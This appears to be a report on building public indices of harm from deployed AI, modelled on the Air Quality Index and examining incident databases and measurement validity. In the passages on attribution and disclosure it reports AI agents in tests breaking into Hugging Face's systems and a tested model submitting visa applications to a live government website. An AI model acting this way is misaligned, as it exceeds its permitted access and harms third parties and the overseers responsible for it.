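# Designing public composite indices of societal harm from deployed AI

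## What an air quality index does, and what an AI harm index would have to copy

A public index of societal harm from artificial intelligence (AI) would be a single figure, published regularly, that shows whether deployed AI systems are doing more harm than they did a year ago. The answer can depend on whether the index measures total harm or harm per use. Total harm may grow simply because more people use AI, even while harm per conversation or per mile driven falls.

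Readers would use the index for different purposes. A member of the public wants to know how worried to be, and about what. A regulator with few inspectors wants to know where to send them. A developer wants to know whether its safeguards work as well as its competitors', and an insurer writing liability cover has to price the loss it expects from a given amount of use. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners in government safety institutes, industry, civil society and universities for *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The interviewees consistently wanted to know which harms are becoming more frequent or more severe, and which matter in their own work. They would need figures for separate harms at least as much as a total, so a headline figure alone would probably serve the general public better than specialists.

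Smuha's *Beyond the individual* (2021) argues that AI can damage interests a whole society holds, such as equality or the rule of law, even when each person's own loss is too small to be worth a lawsuit. Environmental law had already faced this problem with pollution. Among the remedies Smuha borrows from it is public monitoring, in which independent bodies gather and publish information about AI's effects on society.

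### Composite indices

A composite index is one figure computed from several indicators by a stated rule, and an indicator is a single measured series, such as recorded incidents per month. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) define a composite index as a mathematical combination of a set of indicators. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Composite Indicator(s)*, adds that the indicators should ideally rest on a theory of the subject being measured, and that the most common kind of index is a plain average of national scores put on a common scale. Composite indices are popular because a reader can take in one number faster than a dozen trends. The OECD, which publishes many of them, concedes that users often misread these indices because they cannot see how the compilers produced the number and so cannot tell what it measures.

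Several composite AI indices already exist, but most rank countries on something other than harm. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) combines 38 indicators of government policy, civil society activity and background conditions such as the rule of law. Its closest measure of harm is a penalty for governments that deploy AI systems posing "unacceptable risk". The related indices it surveys measure national AI capacity, governments' readiness to use AI and economic preparedness. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes ImpactBench, which grades products instead of countries. The MIT Media Lab and its partners launched this set of tests in October 2026 to find out whether leading models behave in ways that support or undermine users' well-being. The results are useful to a buyer but cannot replace measurements of harm in society,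 just as an emissions test on a car engine cannot replace measurements of the air in the street.

### How the Air Quality Index works

The US Air Quality Index (AQI) is perhaps the most familiar composite index that measures something harmful in the world. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave it that name in a rule, EPA (1999), which also added the category "unhealthy for sensitive groups" to the older Pollutant Standards Index. The AQI puts six pollutants on a common scale from 0 to 500: ozone, fine particles (PM2.5), coarser particles (PM10), carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide.

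The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out the calculation. For each pollutant, the local agency takes the highest concentration that any monitor in its area recorded and cuts it to a fixed number of decimal places. It then looks up the two breakpoints, meaning the concentrations at the bottom and top of a category, between which the reading falls. The pollutant's sub-index, its score on the common scale, follows from one equation, rounded to the nearest whole number:

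```
I = (I_high − I_low) / (B_high − B_low) × (C − B_low) + I_low
```

Here C is the measured concentration, B_low and B_high are the breakpoints on either side of it, and I_low and I_high are the index values at those breakpoints. The index rises in a straight line within each category, and the slope changes from one category to the next. EPA's *Final Updates to the Air Quality Index (AQI) for Particulate Matter* (2024) and the regulation list the current breakpoints for PM2.5, particles small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The last column of the table is calculated from these breakpoints by division.

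| Category | AQI value | PM2.5 over 24 hours (µg/m³) | AQI points per extra µg/m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0–50 | 0.0–9.0 | 5.6 |
| Moderate | 51–100 | 9.1–35.4 | 1.9 |
| Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups | 101–150 | 35.5–55.4 | 2.5 |
| Unhealthy | 151–200 | 55.5–125.4 | 0.7 |
| Very Unhealthy | 201–300 | 125.5–225.4 | 1.0 |
| Hazardous | 301 and above | 225.5 and above (500 at 325.4) | 2.0 |

Suppose the highest PM2.5 reading in a city is 20 micrograms per cubic metre. That lies between 9.1 and 35.4, so the sub-index is (100 − 51) / (35.4 − 9.1) × (20 − 9.1) + 51 = 71.3, which rounds to 71, or "Moderate". Because the slopes are unequal, the index is not proportional to concentration. An AQI of 100 corresponds to almost four times as much PM2.5 as an AQI of 50, not twice as much.

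Now suppose that the same city has ozone at 0.078 parts per million. EPA's *Technical Assistance Document for the Reporting of Daily Air Quality* (2024), the manual for local agencies, gives a sub-index of 126 for this concentration. (One step of the printed calculation has 0.78 instead of 0.078, an error that Ali (2026) reported to the agency.) The city's other sub-index is 71, so the AQI for the day is 126, the higher of the two, and the agency must name ozone as the main pollutant. An average would have been 98.5, which is in the "Moderate" category, and the agency would not have had to say which groups of people are at risk.

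Taking the worst sub-index suits a health warning, because low levels of one pollutant do not help a person whom another is making ill. It also discards information. If PM2.5 in this city rose from 20 to 45, its sub-index would climb to 124 and two pollutants would be above 100, but the published figure would stay at 126. The regulation permits agencies to list the other pollutants' values but does not require this. Averaging instead lets improvement on one harm cancel worsening on another, and any AI index will have to choose between these faults or find a compromise.

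### Why the AQI works

The AQI formula can be simple partly because it starts from a physical quantity. Two instruments in the same air should give the same reading in micrograms per cubic metre, and when they don't, a technician can find out which is wrong. The regulation lets agencies use types of particle monitor that EPA has not approved, provided that a statistical comparison relates their readings to those of approved monitors.

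The monitors are also official, and federal rules govern where they stand. A station should be well away from furnace and incinerator flues, and a street-level carbon monoxide monitor must be at least 10 metres from an intersection. An agency that wants an exception must apply for a waiver and renew it at least every five years. The rules are this detailed because moving a monitor can change the reading even when the air stays the same. Falsified readings are a further danger, which siting rules cannot prevent.

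An AQI value of 100 generally marks the short-term legal limit for a pollutant, and 50 marks the annual limit if there is one. EPA sets both limits from studies of how pollution affects health. When it tightened the annual PM2.5 limit to 9 micrograms in 2024, it also lowered the boundary between "Good" and "Moderate" from 12 to 9. By the formula, a day with 10 micrograms scored 42 under the old breakpoints and scores 53 under the new ones, so the same air moved from "Good" to "Moderate." EPA told the public that the change reflected new knowledge about particles, not worse air. Anyone comparing AQI figures from before and after the new breakpoints took effect in May 2024 has to recompute one set.

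Thresholds with scientific backing can still be contested politically. Under President Trump, EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the 2024 soot limit, arguing among other things that the agency had failed to consider costs to business. In June 2026 three judges unanimously refused, and the limit stands for now (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot pollution*, Associated Press). The case suggests that a threshold with legal consequences needs a justification that can be defended in court, and an index whose cut-off points rested on its compilers' taste would have little to offer.

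The readings are also local and frequent. Metropolitan areas with more than 350,000 people must report every day, and agencies send hourly data for nearly 900 areas to AirNow, a public website and app. A Denver resident can look up this afternoon's air quality in Denver, which is far more useful to them than last year's national average.

Finally, each category comes with guidance on what to do. Above 100, the report must name the groups at particular risk. The Washington State Legislature has published advice that everyone limit time outside when the AQI passes 150 and, above 200, stay inside and filter the indoor air, or go elsewhere if necessary. How closely people follow such advice is an empirical question, but they can at least understand what they are supposed to do.

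### Which of these conditions AI harm lacks

Harm from AI falls short on all five counts. A suicide after months of chatbot conversations, a fraud with a cloned voice and a wrongly refused welfare payment have no common unit. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, describe the available harm data as spread over several dimensions and typically ordinal, so analysts can rank cases but not say how far apart they are. There is also no equivalent of a network of official monitors. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires companies to report certain serious incidents, but no authority has a mandate to pool or publish the reports, and the laws of California and, from 2027, New York cover only a handful of leading developers and the gravest events. In May 2026 no other jurisdiction required reports specific to AI. Researchers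 therefore rely largely on news coverage, which over-represents dramatic events reported in English and gives poor local detail. The closest thing to a threshold is a severity rating. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* sorts incidents into five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 kinds of harm. But those levels grade one event at a time, and no body of research comparable to the studies behind the PM2.5 limit shows what rate of such events should worry a society. Advice for each level is the scarcest of the five. Mengesha and colleagues attach a response to each of four trends, from urgent action where exposure and harm per use are both growing to keeping current policy where both are falling, but these responses are for officials and don't tell residents what to do on a given day.

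A legislature could create official monitors by requiring reports and publishing them, much as clean air laws did, and daily or regional figures could follow. The missing unit is a harder gap to close, because no statute can make a fraud and a suicide measurable in the same unit. The compilers of an AI index would have to assign the relative weights themselves, whereas EPA could rely on pollutant concentrations and medical research.

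Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. A bathroom scale has high construct validity as a measure of weight but low construct validity as a measure of fitness. The AQI does well as a measure of risk from the pollutants it covers, but less well as a measure of everything "air quality" might suggest, since EPA leaves out extreme heat and the toxic substances that US law calls hazardous air pollutants. Counts of AI incidents have a similar gap. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, grew by half each year from 2022 to 2024. One of the database's editors attributed part of the rise to closer attention from journalists. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) accordingly presents its analysis of the same database as a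 study of reporting patterns. A chart of these counts titled "AI harm" would have lower construct validity than the same chart titled "AI harm in the news".

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people are rewarded or punished by it. If a government funds schools by their exam results, some schools will teach better and others will find ways to keep weak pupils out of the exam. A developer whose reputation suffers with every recorded incident can likewise improve its score by making the product safer or by making incidents harder to notice and report, and the second is often cheaper. Poor construct validity makes this worse, because the less closely the score tracks actual harm, the more a developer can improve the score without reducing the harm. An air inspector can sample the air downwind of a factory without the owner's permission, but most of the evidence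 about what happens in AI conversations is on the developers' own servers.

An AI harm index could draw on three kinds of indicators: incident records, misuse rates, and measures of the information ecosystem, meaning the sources, platforms and audiences through which people learn about public matters. None of the three has a physical unit like the AQI's, and which of them belong in the index depends on what its compilers mean by harm.

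## Deciding what the index is supposed to measure

People who agree that AI harm should be measured can still count very different things. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news reports from around the world, separates harm that happened from harm that could have. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. When Mengesha and colleagues consulted the monitor in 2026, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. An index that counted both would start 58% higher than one that counted only incidents.

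### Harm done, near misses and risk

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, makes finer distinctions. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose AI fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. CSET classifies the same fault as a harm event if the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, and a harm issue if the junction is empty. "Harm issue" is CSET's broad term for harm that did not happen but reasonably could have.

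Near misses are useful to engineers, but they cause problems in a public harm index because they are recorded only if somebody chooses to report them. A company that began to report its near misses honestly would look as if it had become more dangerous. Incident records are also often too vague to distinguish near misses from actual harm. Of the first 100 incidents that CSET annotated in the AI Incident Database, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear.

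Attempts are harder still to count. In Verizon's yearly dataset of security incidents, about 87% of the incidents at large financial firms in one year's data and 96% in the next were confirmed data breaches. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that attackers succeed so often, and think it more likely that firms handle failed attacks internally and Verizon's sources never hear of them. A time series of attempts built on such data would mostly track reporting habits.

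Risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. A chemical plant in a crowded city carries a high risk even if it has never had an accident, but it would score zero on an index of past harm until an accident caused some. A low score on an AI harm index is therefore no evidence that rare catastrophes are unlikely, and its publishers should say so beside the figure. Past harm is still the best choice for the headline figure because outsiders can check it. Near misses can go in a separate series.

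### Total harm, slow harm and shared harm

Total harm and harm per use can move in opposite directions. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that when US users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the chatbot encouraged these thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of 4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The total rose by two thirds while the share fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates extrapolate from OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, so the directions are more reliable than the sizes. An index labelled "chatbot harm" could rise or fall depending on which quantity it tracks, so its compilers have to say which one they mean.

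Some harm never appears as an event. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the examples of the energy that AI consumes, students' overreliance on it and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the pattern. The OECD's phrase "series of events" lets small incidents add up to a serious one, but somebody still has to notice the series. Annual surveys and official statistics are better suited to measuring such harm than incident records. Compilers who cannot get them should state this limit in the title by calling the product an index of acute harm.

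Harm to institutions raises the question of who the victim is. CSET's definition requires an entity that experienced the harm, which can be a person, a group, a company, a government agency or the natural environment. Some users of the framework may require that entity to be named, and lower confidence in an election has no obvious named victim. The OECD's definitions do cover damage to democratic processes, but Perset and Aranda classify it as harm to critical infrastructure in countries that treat elections as infrastructure, and as harm to communities elsewhere. The same deepfake campaign could then raise different sub-indices in two countries, so an international index needs one rule for such cases.

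### Harm that AI caused, enlarged or merely accompanied

CSET attributes a harm to AI if it would not have occurred had the AI system been absent or behaved differently. The AI need not be the only cause, and it need not malfunction, so deepfake pornography counts even though the software does what its user wants. Hoffmann and Frase count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians. They do not count the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check.

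The test is less helpful when AI enlarges a harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose a fraudster who used to phone ten people a day now phones a thousand with a cloned voice. The first ten calls needed no AI, but no victim can tell whether theirs was one of them. Mengesha and colleagues take the opposite approach for cyberattacks and count an attack as AI-enabled if the attacker used AI at all. That rule is easy to apply, but it would include an attack in which the intruder only asked a chatbot to correct the spelling of one email. Once nearly every criminal uses AI for something, an index built this way would approach the total for all cybercrime, even if AI had made no attack worse.

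The choice of test also changes which sectors look dangerous. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* compare all the incidents that CSET annotated in one round with those that met its full definition of AI harm. Education had 15 annotated incidents and law enforcement had 16, but only 6 of the education incidents met the definition, compared with 14 in law enforcement. A regulator who assigned inspectors in proportion to all annotated incidents would treat the two sectors about equally, but one who counted only those that met the definition would send more than twice as many inspectors to law enforcement.

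AI also prevents harm. Driverless cars injure people, but so do the human drivers they replace, and Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract the injuries avoided. Few harms have such a clear comparison, so for most indicators an index can only report gross harm, and its publishers should call it that.

### Why leaving out an indicator changes the meaning

Measurement specialists distinguish reflective indicators from formative ones. Reflective indicators are symptoms of one underlying condition. Anxiety makes a person worry, sleep badly and feel restless, so answers to questions about these tend to rise and fall together, and a questionnaire that loses one of its twenty questions still measures anxiety, only a little less precisely. Formative indicators together make up what is being measured. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* gives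 socio-economic status as the typical case, which combines occupation, education, residence and income. These need not change together, since a person who loses half their income has a lower status but the same education.

Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, sets out the algebra, which in simplified form is:

```
Reflective:  y_i = λ_i × η + ε_i
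Composite:   c = w_1 × x_1 + w_2 × x_2 + … + w_n × x_n
```

In the first line, η is the hidden condition, λ_i is how strongly the condition shows in indicator y_i, and ε_i is the error in that indicator. In the second, c is the index, each x is an indicator, and each w is its weight. The second line has no hidden condition, so the compilers define c by choosing its indicators and weights.

A harm index is mostly formative, because no single condition makes voice-clone fraud, wrongful arrests after face recognition errors and injuries from driverless cars rise and fall together. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008), in *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators*, quote an older rule that "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct". Suppose an index averages those three harms, and each stood at 100 last year. If fraud rises to 130, injuries stay at 100 and wrongful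 arrests fall to 70, the index stays at 100 and the headline is "no change". If the compilers leave out arrests because police forces are slow to publish the figures, the same changes put the index at 115 and the headline is "AI harm up 15%".

Questionnaire designers often discard an item that correlates poorly with the rest. With formative indicators this would be a mistake, since wrongful arrests are just as harmful whether or not they correlate with fraud. Adding an indicator also starts a new series, so compilers have to recompute the earlier years. Within a sub-index, indicators can still be reflective. Bank refunds, police complaints and victim surveys all measure the same voice-clone fraud, so if they move in different directions, at least one of them is flawed.

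Some methodologists object to both models. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, argues that the causes behind a score are generally several things rather than one, however the score is built. Franke and colleagues offer a way to check this. If an index acts as a single cause, all its indicators must affect outcomes in the same proportions. If a rise in the index increased insurance claims twice as much as it reduced trust in the news, then car injuries and deepfakes would each need the same two-to-one effect, which is hardly plausible. The headline figure is better understood as a summary, like a household's total spending. Anyone who claims that AI harm has reduced public trust should say which harm, which requires the separate indicators.

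### The harm taxonomies in use

Compilers can start from an existing list of harms, such as CSET's framework, which divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is observable and verifiable, and includes injury, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The suggested intangible categories are detrimental content, bias, invasion of privacy, and violations of human or civil rights or of democratic norms. CSET's annotators disagreed more about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI-controlled camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the match. Hoffmann and Frase observe that some people would call this a disappointment, and others would call it emotional distress to the fans or the referee.

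The framework is designed for users to adapt. In its work on the AI Incident Database, CSET recorded only three categories of intangible harm, leaving out privacy and psychological harm. CSET says it annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents with a language model instead of human annotators. Its 13 harm categories are ten from CSET plus psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. One incident can fall into several categories, so adding up the category totals would count some incidents more than once. The lowest severity level, "negligible", also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type. MIT states that the scale misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement. An index that used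 only this tracker would leave out what may be one of AI's largest effects on society.

| Scheme | Kinds of harm | Harm that nearly happened | Required link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (Perset and Aranda) | Health, critical infrastructure, rights, and property, communities or environment | Separate class, "hazard" | AI "directly or indirectly" leads to the harm |
| CSET (Hoffmann and Frase) | Tangible and intangible, with categories users can add | Included as a "harm issue", distinct from a "harm event" | Harm would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour |
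| AI Incident Database | People, property or the environment | Included | AI system is "implicated" |
| MIT tracker (MIT) | 13 categories, five severity levels each | As in the AI Incident Database | As in the AI Incident Database |

Taxonomies also differ because they are written for different readers. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, argue that most existing ones serve practitioners and governments and overlook the wider public. Their own, based on more than 1,500 documented incidents and issues, has nine main categories and 69 sub-categories. That is far too many for a headline index, but the taxonomy makes a good checklist.

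### Writing each indicator as a question

A category such as "financial loss" is still too vague to count. Mengesha and colleagues propose making it precise with a format they call SORT: Subject (who or what is at risk), Opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), Risk event (the harm to count) and Timeframe. Questions take the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" They modelled SORT on a format doctors use to frame clinical questions.

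Hoffmann and Frase recount how the Dutch tax authority used a risk prediction system that wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. A good question for an analyst to ask is how many families in the Netherlands whose childcare benefit claims were flagged by a fraud-detection model lost payments that a review later restored, in each calendar year. The authority's files should contain the data needed to answer this. To see whether the model added to the harm, the analyst can ask the same about families it did not flag. The count misses families who never sought a review, and it will always be too low for the latest year because reviews take time.

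"How many AI users has AI misled?" would be a bad question for an index. It covers almost anyone with a phone. It doesn't account for how often each person could have been misled, so someone who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as someone who talks to one every evening. Two annotators would seldom agree on who was misled, and without a timeframe the count can only rise.

A question can also be too precise. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance. A database search would find few full matches but many partial ones, such as adult cases or suicide attempts. Their software does not report a trend if either period has fewer than three full matches, and it flags a question as possibly too narrow if partial matches greatly outnumber full ones. Answering one question takes them an hour or two, so updating an index with fifteen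 indicators would take perhaps a working week. That is not long for a public statistic, although finding good data for each question would take much longer.

### Harm, risk and conduct indices

A harm index records what has happened to people and institutions. A risk index estimates what could happen and how bad it would be. A conduct index grades what companies do, for instance whether they publish audits. These indices can give different results without any of them being wrong, since a careful company with a billion users may well do more total harm than a careless one with a thousand.

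The AI Pluralism Index is a conduct index, like the better-known Foundation Model Transparency Index and AI Safety Index. Mushkani designed it in *Measuring What Matters* to show how much the people affected by AI can shape it. It averages four equally weighted pillars: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Each indicator is scored from 0 to 1 and earns credit only if there is public evidence, such as an audit report or a policy with a date and a scope.

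In the pilot, OpenAI came first with 0.32 and Anthropic second with 0.20. UNICEF's innovation office scored about 0.14, which would be a strange result if the index measured harm. These scores average only the indicators for which Mushkani found evidence, about 40% for OpenAI and a median of about 18% across the group. Mushkani also defines a strict score that counts missing evidence as zero and an optimistic score that counts it as full marks. If OpenAI's gaps are spread evenly across the pillars, its strict score would be about 0.13 and its optimistic score about 0.73.

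The index does not penalise companies for disclosing incidents, and it gives them credit for accountability when they publish a post-mortem. This is sensible for a conduct index, because a penalty would reward silence. But a company could have a year of serious accidents, document them thoroughly and see its score rise. A harm index should therefore exclude conduct scores. One of its most useful applications would be testing whether good conduct reduces harm, which is impossible if the index already counts good conduct.

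### Tests of validity

Kruasom lists the evidence that supports a formative measure, including coverage of the subject, relations with outside measures and sensitivity to omitted indicators. Four tests are practical to run on an AI harm index before publication.

1. Content coverage. The compilers take a taxonomy that somebody else wrote, such as the 69 sub-categories of Abercrombie and colleagues, mark which ones have an indicator, and publish the blanks.
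2. Agreement with an independent measure. *Construction and Preliminary Validation of a Multidimensional Physical Health Assessment System for Preschool Children in China* (2026) compared its index with a short questionnaire for parents. The compilers of an AI index could compare a fraud sub-index based on police complaints with a survey of victims. If both measures draw on the same news reports, their agreement proves nothing.
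3. Response to a known event. From OpenAI's figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that undesired answers in ChatGPT conversations about self-harm fell from about 60% in July 2025 to 8% by October, after model updates. An indicator of harm per conversation built on other data, such as outside testers' conversations with the same product, should fall in the same months.
4. No response to mere publicity. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Compilers can pick a week when the press returned to an old case, perhaps because of a court hearing, and check that the index did not move.

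## Counting harm from incident databases

Most AI incidents that the public can look up are in the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, or the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. All three rely mainly on journalists to find incidents, but they turn news stories into records in different ways, so one record does not represent the same thing in each collection.

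### How a news story becomes a record

Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and its editors decide whether to accept it. Contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). The editors group all reports of the same event into one incident, so even the event with the most reports, 58, counts once. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the data in March 2025, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Most contributors had sent one report, but a handful had sent hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors. The count therefore depends partly on how much time a few people have. In September 2026 the newest incident on the database's front page was number 1697, which should be close to the total if the numbering has few gaps.

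The OECD's monitor is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the majority label, so an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe one. Another model writes the summary and rates the severity from three articles. It also compares the event with the ten most similar records to decide whether the event is new. The published method includes no human approval of individual records, and the OECD does not verify the articles.

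The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, so a death in March and the lawsuit over it in June could count as two incidents. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older records, so a trend line that crosses that date may combine two ways of counting. The public rarely hears about these details. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* cited a rise of almost 50% in the OECD's figures between April and October as a sign that incidents were surging, but an increase in news coverage could produce the same rise.

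As with the AI Incident Database, the public submits cases to AIAAIC, mostly from news and trade media, and editors review them. Richards and colleagues put its size in the hundreds in 2025, and no more recent total is available. AIAAIC often gives only the year of an incident, which is too coarse for a monthly index.

The OECD's monitor listed 14,530 incidents and hazards when Mengesha and colleagues consulted it, more than eight times the AI Incident Database's highest incident number, although both cover the whole world and include near misses. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance among 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. An index that switched from one source to another would jump even if harm had not changed.

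Records in the same database can represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matches for 2024, each a single suicide, and 12 for 2025. The 2025 matches were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three broader stories, one of them about OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users were affected. The 12 records represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. From 2024 to 2025, the number of records rose sixfold and the number of cases they represented rose at least five-thousandfold, but neither is a believable estimate of how much the harm itself grew.

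### Severity ratings by a language model

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its records from the AI Incident Database, so it has the same gaps. The tracker's page gives a total of 1,600 incidents. A company called Arcola AI runs the language model that sorts the incidents and rates their severity. The model works only from the incident reports, some of which are much more detailed than others.

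Nobody yet knows how well these ratings match those of human experts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says it has used spot-checks to correct misclassifications but has not completed a systematic validation study, and it advises readers to treat trends as indicative. Spot-checks can reveal errors, but they do not provide an error rate that an index could include in its margin of uncertainty.

Human experts also disagree with one another. Two members of Jiao and colleagues' team separately coded 150 of the child-related incidents. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for how the system had failed. By convention, firm conclusions require an alpha above 0.80. Agreement was also only moderate on whether a plausible worst case applied, a judgement that is probably closer to rating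 severity than the other two.

A useful validation would have two experts independently rate a random sample of the tracker's incidents, then compare the model's agreement with each expert to the experts' agreement with each other. It should also check for systematic errors, such as rating vividly written stories as more severe, because these do not cancel out over 1,600 incidents as random errors partly do. If MIT changes the model, it needs to rate the whole archive again, or the severity trend may reflect the change of model.

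### From a harm to a record

A harm is recorded only if somebody notices it (detection), connects it to an AI system (attribution) and makes it public (disclosure), and a database then includes it (capture). Different kinds of harm are missed at each step.

Harm is most likely to go undetected when the victim sees only an outcome. The AI Incident Database includes the case of Rebecca Green, an Australian patient. An AI system that transcribed her appointment added a false claim of illegal drug use to her medical record. A patient who never reads their notes would not find such an error. Diffuse harm, such as that from an unfair credit-scoring model, also mostly goes undetected.

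Attribution can take much longer than detection. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on its own models had done it during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). If the developer does not come forward, a victim may never learn whose model was responsible. In October 2024 a man stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zurich. The AI Incident Database added the case only in September 2026, after the indictment described how he had used ChatGPT to prepare. Voice-clone fraud and attacks using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, are especially likely to go uncounted for lack of attribution.

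Whether an incident is disclosed depends on whether the people who know about it have a reason to speak. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general US duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website in May and August 2026. The public learned of this in October. Victims also stay silent, for instance when a sexual deepfake embarrasses them or a settlement forbids them to talk. The OECD acknowledges on its *AI Incidents* page that incidents reported in the media are probably a small subset of the total.

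Incident databases can miss public events or add them late. A Kansas television station reported in October 2022 that a police lieutenant had used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. The AI Incident Database added the case almost four years later. Databases are also likely to miss local stories, non-English stories, and repeated cases of a familiar type of fraud.

The rates at the four steps multiply. Suppose there are 1,000 harms and people detect 50% of them, attribute 40% of those to AI, and disclose 50% of what they attribute. If the databases capture 50% of what is disclosed, they will hold 50 records. If they captured 75% instead, they would hold 75 records, a rise of 50% with no change in harm. For most kinds of AI harm, nobody knows any of the four rates.

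### A check against mandatory reports

California provides a rare check on this process. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on its public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days or face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these reports with the autonomous-vehicle records in the AI Incident Database, which covered 75 incidents from 565 media reports between July 2014 and February 2025. The mean reporting delay was 170 days. With such a delay, a monthly index would have to keep revising its past figures, or it would always show a fall in the latest months, whether or not harm had fallen.

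From January 2019, when the two series began to overlap, the database had zero to four incidents a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between them was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. The researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, in case the news was late. The highest correlation was 0.199, and none was statistically significant.

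They then gave every month in each series one of six labels, from no evidenced occurrence to rare and mitigated, and counted how often the labels matched. They did so in 15.3% of months. Two unrelated series with the same mixture of labels would match in 9.7% of months by luck. Cohen's kappa expresses how much better than luck the agreement is:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
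      = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097)
      = 0.062
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so the database was almost no help in predicting which phase the DMV data would show. A method for finding sudden changes in level found five in the DMV data and three in the database, and only two fell in the same month. The database missed changes that the researchers link to the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise, a driverless taxi company.

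Kappa here compares labels for whole months, so it does not show what share of collisions the database missed. The database had no incident in 54% of the months, whereas the DMV received at least one report every month, so more than half of the labels could not have matched. The 75 incidents also included some that the DMV data would not normally cover, namely Tesla crashes in which a human was supervising the car and a few events outside California. The paper counts 85 overlapping months although its dates span only 74, so its exact percentages may need correcting. A fairer comparison might find somewhat better agreement, but the database would still be a poor monthly measure of collisions.

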